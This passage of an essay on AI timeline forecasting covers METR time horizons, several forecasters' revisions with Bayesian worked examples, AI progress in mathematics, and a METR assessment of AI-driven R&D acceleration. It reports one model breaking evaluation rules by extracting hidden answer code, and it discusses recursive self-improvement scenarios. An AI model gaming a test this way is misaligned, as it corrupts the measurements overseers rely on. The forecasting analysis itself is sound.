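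The cut from 25% to 15% is also easy to reproduce. Suppose very fast progress in 2025 had a 55% chance if full automation was coming before 2029 and a 15% chance if it wasn't, which makes its overall chance 25%. When fast progress doesn't happen, the probability of full automation before 2029 falls to 15%. If it had happened, that probability would have risen to 55%. These likelihoods are invented, but they are consistent with the view of someone who had called fast progress "pretty plausible".

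Greenblatt also worked forwards from the trend. The first step was AI that succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person a month. Greenblatt guessed that the horizon would double every 170 days over the next two years, which put this step four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance. Automating research engineering might then take another two years, and automating all AI research a further three months to a year and a half. The middle values add up to a date in 2032, which roughly matches Greenblatt's 45% chance of reaching that last step by the start of 2033.

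Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would soon come so much faster than the last that the average doubling time halved. Greenblatt gave this a 10% or 15% chance. Both expected such an acceleration eventually, because an AI that can notice and fix all its own mistakes could keep working on a task of any length.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the revision was based on the year as a whole. A better reason for caution, unknown in August, emerged when METR measured GPT-5 again on the larger set of tasks. Its horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes, with an interval from about two hours to eight. This reduced its shortfall from the fast scenario to a factor of 2.2, from 3.5 in the original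 measurement. The corrected figure still supported the direction of Greenblatt's revision, but part of the original shortfall came from the choice of tasks.

### The same result for three forecasters

Eli Lifland thought METR's results should move people's forecasts in different directions. In the discussion of *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* in 2025, he wrote that Kokotajlo was right to lower his 50% estimate for AGI by 2027 a bit. Lifland thought his own estimate of 20–25% should stay about the same, and that anyone at 10% or less should probably go up.

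Forecasters can move in opposite directions on the same evidence without violating Bayes' rule. If they all agreed on a single likelihood ratio for AGI by 2027, they would have to move the same way. However, "AGI by 2027" and its opposite each cover several possible courses of events, and people who weight these differently can arrive at different likelihood ratios.

Suppose three forecasters agree that the chance of AGI by 2027 is 80% if AI progress is explosive, 20% if it is steady and zero if it is stalling. METR then reports fast but steady growth. The forecasters agree that this result had a 30% chance if progress is explosive, 60% if it is steady and 10% if it is stalling. They differ only in how likely they thought each scenario was before the report.

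| Forecaster | Explosive | Steady | Stalling | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 30% | 15% | 50% | 47% |
| Second | 10% | 75% | 15% | 23% | 23% |
| Third | 2% | 30% | 68% | 8% | 16% |

The first forecaster mainly learns that progress is not explosive, while the third mainly learns that it is not stalling. Two people can therefore react to the same chart in opposite ways without either making a mistake, as long as each can say what they expected beforehand.

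In early 2026, METR's time horizon was still doubling every four months, which Wiblin found impressive but had expected, so it did not change his forecast. However, useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than he had expected. Overall, he moved his forecast for AGI about one year earlier.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

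The agents that surprised Wiblin arrived with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October, but by December he was comparing their effect on his profession to an earthquake. Some of this shift may have been a threshold effect, in which a tool improves steadily but people start using it all at once when it becomes worth the trouble. 80,000 Hours was not sure that the underlying technology had started improving faster.

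On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 was at about five hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, a year's growth takes it to

5 × 2^(365/d) hours

The answer depends on which years are used to estimate d. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) later gave three possible figures, counting from 1 January. Cotra also noticed that she should have counted from the release of Opus 4.5, five weeks earlier, which raises all three.

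| Period used | Doubling time | End of 2026, from 1 January | End of 2026, from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little because recent growth might be faster. Her median implies a doubling every 161 days, and her 80th percentile implies one every 122 days. She therefore gave only about a 20% chance that growth would keep up its pace since 2024, and a lower chance that it would match the previous year's pace.

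Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a calculation error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the year implied a horizon of 11 hours after half of the year's doublings, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded that within six weeks.

The measurement itself was weak evidence about which trend was right. By early February the slowest of the three trends predicted a horizon of about 6.3 hours and the fastest about 8. Both lie well inside METR's interval. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 12 hours is only about 1.3 times as probable on the fastest trend as on the slowest. (Errors shared between models make comparisons somewhat sharper than this.)

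Cotra had other reasons to revise her forecast. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four every time. Agents working from very precise instructions had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. And she had overlooked how fast horizons grew in 2025, which she could have calculated in January. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from 12 hours in February takes about three doublings, or one every 3.5 months, so her revised forecast continues the 2025 trend from a later starting point.

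She concluded that she would have done better to predict the next year from the last one than from the last seven. That method works if the recent pace has a lasting cause, such as companies learning to train models by reinforcement learning, but works badly if the cause is temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up such a sizable share of companies' computing power that it could no longer expand so quickly.

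A recent trend also depends more on the choice of tasks than a long one does. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time from 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old figures for the earliest models, but the doubling time from 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises the growth forecast for one year from tenfold to seventeenfold, with no new AI model involved. Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can cross that range with little improvement. This could exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024, but it does not explain the growth in 2025, when horizons went from about one hour to more than five.

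A forecaster in January 2026 could reasonably have given the two views equal weight. The geometric mean of 16 and 43 hours is 26 hours, close to Cotra's median, so her median was defensible. But her range was too narrow. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours was too low, given that two sensible readings of the same chart differed by a factor of nearly three and a third was higher still.

By the middle of the year, METR could barely measure models' time horizons. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes broke the rules, in one case by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, no better than Opus 4.6's, if METR counted the attempts that broke the rules as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

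METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this result matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is less than half her revised guess. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but her correction may have been too large.

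### Easily checked software

Greenblatt reversed course at about the same time as Cotra. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026, raised the probability of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to perhaps 26%, returning it almost exactly to its level at the start of 2025. A reversal of this size is not a sign of bad forecasting, since a rational forecaster at 15% can give up to a 58% chance of later reaching 26%. Greenblatt admitted that the numbers were unstable and had moved noticeably in the preceding week.

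Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had each beaten Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt had also mistakenly assumed that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now looked about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

On such tasks an AI can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and start again. A bad decision does little harm, because a later test exposes it. Greenblatt had accounted for how easily companies can train models on checkable work, but not for the models' ability to check their own work as they go. In one trial, Greenblatt had agents work on two pieces of software that would take between 3 and 30 person-years to build. Given instructions that took an hour or two to write, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of poor quality.

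It is less clear what this implies for automating AI research. Little of that research is cheap to check, because testing an idea often requires an expensive training run. Someone also has to judge which ideas are worth testing. When Greenblatt gave the same system a hard research problem, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It chose ideas badly and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than coding.

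METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, Greenblatt had several reasons to move the date earlier. AI had done something Greenblatt thought was still some way off, and its horizon on these tasks seemed to be doubling faster each time, an acceleration that had until then been theoretical. Fast, cheap coding would also speed up some of the research. Doubling the odds seems about right, because the evidence is strong for coding but thin for judgement.

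### The AI 2027 authors, April 2025 to April 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed their forecasts in the same way, and the AI Futures Project published their reasons along with the dates. These are their medians for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 dates apply the group's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
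| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later mostly because of events and argument. He largely agreed with Greenblatt's August post after a conversation about it, and by November he thought the world was running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland also moved his forecast later, but mostly because his models changed. According to 80,000 Hours, the group's first model had left out the tendency of AI improvements to become harder to find, and including it added one to two years. That tendency already existed in April 2025, so this part of the delay does not reflect how AI progressed between then and November.

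Newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The group objected that the coverage confused modes with medians, and that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was once confident in that year. Several papers also mistook the date on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and his most likely year by about one.

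By April 2026 both Kokotajlo and Lifland had reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's coding milestone, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Partly because the project had added METR's new task set and three new models to its data, they cut their estimates of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

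A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and a working month is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon required | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | April 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | November 2029 |
| 4 months | 1 year | May 2029 |

The faster doubling time makes the forecast date 17 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it another six months earlier. (The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets progress accelerate.) Most of the change therefore comes from the doubling time, which is based on measurements. The lower requirement is a judgement about how useful an AI with a given horizon would be, and Kokotajlo made it in response to Opus 4.6, which had also helped to shorten the doubling time. Using Opus 4.6 for both changes is fair if it was more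 useful in practice than its horizon suggested, but it counts the same evidence twice if he was only impressed by how long its tasks were.

Another setting, for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, influenced the model's forecast more than either number. The METR author who wrote about the measure's limits noted that changing this setting alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There was little data for estimating it.

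## Mathematics, 2021 to 2026: what one field's progress says about the rest

METR's time horizons mostly measure software work. Mathematics has a longer record of dated forecasts, and forecasters missed by more. In 2021 the best AI model solved about 7% of a set of high-school competition problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This statement about the spacing of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

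That month Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and gave mathematics as a main reason for the change. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen the same results and still put his median for full automation at 2040. Whether either of them updated his forecast by the right amount depends on how strongly a surprise in one field is evidence about progress in the others.

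### Forecasts and results

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four AI benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022 and to 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was bold and doubted that he would have predicted even 50%. Google reached 50.3% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) called progress on MATH "much faster than predicted" in a talk titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

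The contest's entry form may explain a little of the failure. One contest forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, complained that the form limited how wide a distribution could be. The forecaster thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the result on MMLU, the exam benchmark, inside the 90% interval. But the MMLU forecast was only 11 points too low, while the MATH forecast was 37 points too low.

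In July 2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his new distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. One bad miss had been enough to correct the next year's range. The 2021 forecast for 2025 looked worse as time passed. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed at the start of 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

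The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems over two days. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, were arguing about whether AI would advance in jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. Christiano settled on about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky on at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold in July 2025. That was about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky by two to one. Both had thought gold unlikely, so the result was only a modest win for Yudkowsky.

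The forecasts of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven in September 2026, after 88 hours. A forecaster with a thirty-year median and a constant chance of success per year would have given this a 4% chance within 21 months. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

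| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | about 13% (made in 2021) | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 57% (2021) | 68% |
| MATH score by 2025 | 52% (2021) | 94.8% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | about 8% (Christiano); at least 16% (Yudkowsky) | July 2025 |
| Famous open problem solved | median about 2054 (December 2024) | September 2026 |

The results that followed make it hard to believe that the first famous solution was a fluke that relied on an unusual shortcut. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, selected from about 4,000 it had given its model because the model had succeeded on them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that the computing for a typical result cost $100 to $1,000. One of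 OpenAI's papers, which took more effort than usual, proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before the full hypothesis was proved. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction".

Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the foundation Coefficient Giving, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By his count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven of those, according to a passage by Binder quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

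Even forecasters who had just underestimated AI progress underestimated it again. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that the prediction had failed, but on a second look she found the case less clear than she had assumed (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### One ability or many

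This progress should shorten forecasts for mathematics, but it should affect forecasts for AGI or full automation much less, because those require AI to master even the slowest field. Suppose there are ten fields, including mathematics, and each independently has a 90% chance of being automated by 2040. The chance that all ten are automated by then is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If AI finishes mathematics early, nine fields remain, and the chance rises by about four percentage points to 0.9⁹, or 39%.

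If instead a single general ability drives progress in every field, progress in mathematics measures that ability, and rapid progress there means that other fields are about to speed up too.

A forecaster can combine both pictures in one calculation. At the end of 2024, this forecaster gives AI's pace in any given field a 20% chance of being fast, a 40% chance of being middling and a 40% chance of being slow. At a fast pace, AI takes over the field's work between 2027 and 2035, with every year equally likely. At a middling pace this happens between 2036 and 2055, and at a slow pace later or never. The forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2026 if its pace in mathematics is fast, 5% if it is middling and 1% if it is slow. The overall chance is 7.4%, so a solution by then would leave the forecaster about as surprised as Todd was.

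When the solution arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a fast pace in mathematics from 20% to 68%. What it does to the arrival date of full automation depends on the link between mathematics and the slowest field, which might be office work. Call the link s. With probability s, the slow field shares the pace of mathematics, and otherwise its pace is unrelated. The new probability of each pace in the slow field is then

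s × (new probability for mathematics) + (1 − s) × (old probability)

| Link between mathematics and the slow field | Fast | Middling | Slow | Median for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one general ability) | 68% | 27% | 5% | August 2033 |
| 50% | 44% | 34% | 23% | September 2039 |
| 10% (nearly separate fields) | 25% | 39% | 37% | start of 2049 |
| 0%, or before the surprise | 20% | 40% | 40% | end of 2050 |

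The same theorem therefore moves the median by seventeen years in the top row and by two in the third. It doesn't help show which row is right, because the forecaster gave it a 7.4% chance in all of them. Someone who became more convinced in the autumn of 2026 that intelligence is one general thing would need evidence from outside mathematics to justify the change.

Evidence about the link has to come from the other fields. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to the 100% and 10% rows, which puts the median in spring 2038 after the theorem. The forecaster then finds that AI in office work has advanced about as people expected. The chance of this was 20% if the pace in office work is fast, 60% if it is middling and 50% if it is slow. The finding lowers the weight on a strong link from 50% to 41%, and it makes a fast pace in office work less likely under either row. The overall median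 moves back to August 2046, which undoes about two-thirds of the change the theorem caused.

The inputs are invented, but the order of the steps matters in practice. People who revise their forecasts right after a mathematical breakthrough, without checking less striking developments, have done only the first half of the calculation.

### The case for a shared ability

People could learn little about AI in general from most specialised systems of the past, because a system built for one task, such as chess, couldn't do unrelated ones, such as writing a letter. The models that now prove theorems belong to the same families as those that write software and answer email, and their makers train them in much the same way, so their abilities probably have something in common.

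Test scores also suggest that AI has not advanced much further in mathematics than in other areas. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general capability index, and calculates separate indexes for software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows that on this measure Anthropic's Claude models have been better at software than their general index would suggest, and worse at mathematics. Two recent models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored within a point of their general index in mathematics. At the start of 2026 the best general score was rising by about 15.5 points a year, so a point equals between three and four weeks of progress.

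The variety of results within mathematics is also evidence of a broad ability. Only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's October release ended in a counterexample, the kind of result that brute search could explain, since a single case is enough to refute a general claim. Binder found a similar share across the top 300 problems, where counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some of OpenAI's solutions also carried an idea from one area to another, which is a good part of what people mean by general intelligence. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, borrowed from a distant branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

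Each time AI passed a test in mathematics, there was a reasonable argument that the next test required a different kind of ability, first for proofs after numerical answers, then for new results after known ones. Todd's 7% rested on an argument like this. Several such arguments have failed within five years, so forecasters should trust the next one less, including the argument that office work requires a different kind of ability from mathematics.

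However, the index leaves out work that full automation requires but that nobody has managed to turn into a short, written, gradable test. In a May 2026 newsletter, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI advised designers of new benchmarks to give up at least one of four features: text only, short tasks, easy grading, and questions that human experts still answer better than AI. Most older benchmarks have the first three, so an index built from them can show only that AI's abilities move together across tasks of that kind.

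### Fields where nobody can check the answer

The best argument for treating mathematics separately is that a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems and supplies a program that tests any proposed solution to them. One of these problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a laptop can confirm one in a moment. The program Lean similarly checks proofs, and 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof.

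As with software, automatic checking makes training cheaper and lets the finished model make many attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, there is no way to tell a correct answer from the wrong ones, so choosing one of the thousand is no better than making a single attempt.

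This also changes what counts as good performance. Mathematicians were stunned when OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried. An accountant could not keep a job by completing 9% of clients' tax returns correctly, or even 90% without knowing which ones were correct.

Patel had used tax returns as his example in June 2025. In a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) post, he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He expected AI to be slow to learn to use a computer this well, partly because it may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job properly, so each lesson takes a long time. There is also no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet, and even training methods that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working. He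 thought the bigger problem for office work in general was that the models did not improve with practice as an employee does. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

Progress on driverless cars and robots has been slower still. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since had to expand city by city. A car can't try a junction a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which would be after the Riemann hypothesis was settled.

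Even in Steinhardt's contest, progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering fell short of the forecast in the same year that MATH scores far exceeded theirs. AI's ability is also uneven within mathematics, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, thought it might stay that way.

AI has also exceeded forecasts in office work, but by much less than in mathematics. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The theorems have had little effect outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he was sure that some uses would follow if people came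 to understand the ideas in the results.

I don't think either end of the table fits this evidence. If the link were 100%, progress in office work should have surprised people nearly as much as progress in mathematics did. If it were 10%, it would be a little odd that progress on software, exam questions and office tasks all beat expectations in the same few years. A link near the middle fits better, though a 50% link already accounts for eleven of the seventeen years.

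### Patel's route through AI research

Patel's own argument requires a weaker link between fields than this, because it depends on progress carrying over to only one field, AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have guessed superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. In his view, automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

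On this account, mathematics matters to office workers even if AI is not yet good at their work, as long as it is good at AI research, because that research would produce AI that can do office work. Kokotajlo had made the same point in reply to Patel's 2025 post, arguing that an innovation that might otherwise come in 2032, such as learning on the job, would arrive within months once AI was doing the research. Greenblatt, also replying, expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

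Patel therefore still has the same complaint about the models, though he has changed his mind about who will fix the problem and how soon. After the November essay, a reader who used AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like what it described. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that missing learning abilities do hold the models back, and that it would be naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

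The argument depends on AI research being like mathematics. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proof while showing very little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel agrees but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians often prove theorems to gain understanding, whereas an AI company wants a training recipe that works and doesn't much care why. He therefore thinks that working through thousands of small, well-defined questions might be an excellent way to improve a model, even though it is a poor way to do mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

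This example illustrates what persistence and wide reading might achieve, but it makes them look more effective than they would have been, because we now know which ideas to combine. A researcher in 2015 would have faced a great many plausible combinations and would have had to train a model to test each one. The comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because Lean can check a proof with very little computation, while a serious test of a training recipe can occupy a large number of chips for weeks. Greenblatt's trial earlier in the year points to the same difficulty: agents did months of coding but made about a week's progress or less on a research problem.

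Patel gave no probabilities for this revision, so any estimate of its size is a guess. If "the better part of a decade" implied a 25% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, and he now puts the chance at 60%, his odds have risen 4.5-fold. In the worked example, mathematics alone would produce that increase only with a link of about 70%, which is high, though he also had evidence from inside the AI companies that their research was speeding up. The milestone had also become harder. In June 2025 he gave even odds of AI learning any white-collar job like a person by 2032, and he now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

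The timing of Patel's update is harder to defend than its size. By his own account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, barely managed school competition problems in 2024, won Olympiad gold in 2025, and were solving minor open problems early in 2026. Someone following that progress should have been updating all along, yet he places most of his change in the three months before November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained of this pattern in Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the month's revisions went in the right direction, but many looked like people making up for updates they had failed to make earlier. He also worried that some were now going too far.

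### Erdil's 2040

Erdil can take the progress in mathematics seriously and still keep his forecast date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI researchers, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world, could keep making AI better at using them, with each improvement speeding up the next. In the extreme outcome, this loop would run through many factors of ten before it stopped, and deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel's summary of the debate puts Erdil's chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

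When AI solves open mathematical problems, that is evidence about whether it can do research. It is very little evidence about whether research alone, without more chips, can sustain a loop of AI improving AI, because mathematicians, unlike AI researchers, don't have to wait for computing clusters.

The chance of an explosion before 2029 depends on how likely AI is to automate AI research by then and how likely that automation is to set off an explosion. Suppose the autumn's results lead two forecasters to double their probability of automation before 2029, from 30% to 60%. If one thinks automation would set off an explosion one time in three, that forecaster's chance of an explosion before 2029 rises from 10% to 20%, the two ends of Erdil's own range. If the other thinks it would do so four times in five, the chance rises from 24% to 48%, nearly Kokotajlo's figure. Both update equally on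 the mathematics, but they disagree about how likely automation is to set off an explosion, and the mathematics has no bearing on that.

Erdil's median of 2040 also overstates how far he is from the others. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, his 20% by the end of 2028 leaves 30 percentage points to reach the median between 2029 and 2040, or about two and a half a year, compared with nearly ten a year before then. His forecast is therefore most concentrated in the next two years, like those of people with much earlier medians. If the 20% were 50% and everything else stayed the same, his median would move from 2040 to the end of 2028. Patel said after the conversation that the two men agreed the difference in probability was not huge.

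Erdil does not say why full automation should take until 2040 if there is no explosion, but slow progress in physical work and in work that is hard to grade provides a reason. He has made testable predictions in these areas. Besides his laundry prediction, he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Neither task looks much like proving theorems, so the results will be direct evidence on whether progress in mathematics carries over to other fields. If robots can fold laundry well before he predicts, that would be a reason to forecast full automation earlier than 2040, and a forecaster could decide today how much earlier.

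## The November 2026 report of faster progress at Anthropic

Theorems are indirect evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research, but on 5 November 2026 METR published a direct estimate for one company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason the pace was still so high. Such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. Five days after the assessment came out, the project's forecasters all said that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

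### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

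The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would mean that part of the recent rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so Anthropic's figure could be the better guide.

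The estimate depends a good deal on unreleased models, the latest of which raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. The internal models make that reading hard to sustain. The difference matters for forecasting because a one-off jump worth a year of progress would double the pace only for the year in which it happened.

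METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

These findings cover only well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was unsure how far the benchmarks track broader ability, and scores on many of them are close to the maximum.

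### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model tracks effective computation, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Each simulation starts with assumed growth rates for computing power and research staff, and an assumed amount of effective computation needed for an Automated Coder (AC). As AI approaches that level, it does more of the coding, so researchers find better algorithms sooner and effective computation grows faster. AI also improves at research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. A simulation reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when a company could do without its human researchers.

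Each forecaster supplies a range for every uncertain value in the model. The program draws a value from each range, simulates the future with those values, and repeats this many times. The model's probability of reaching a milestone by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

Until August 2026, the requirement for an Automated Coder came from METR's time horizons, and the forecast date depended heavily on disputed settings. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the requirement.

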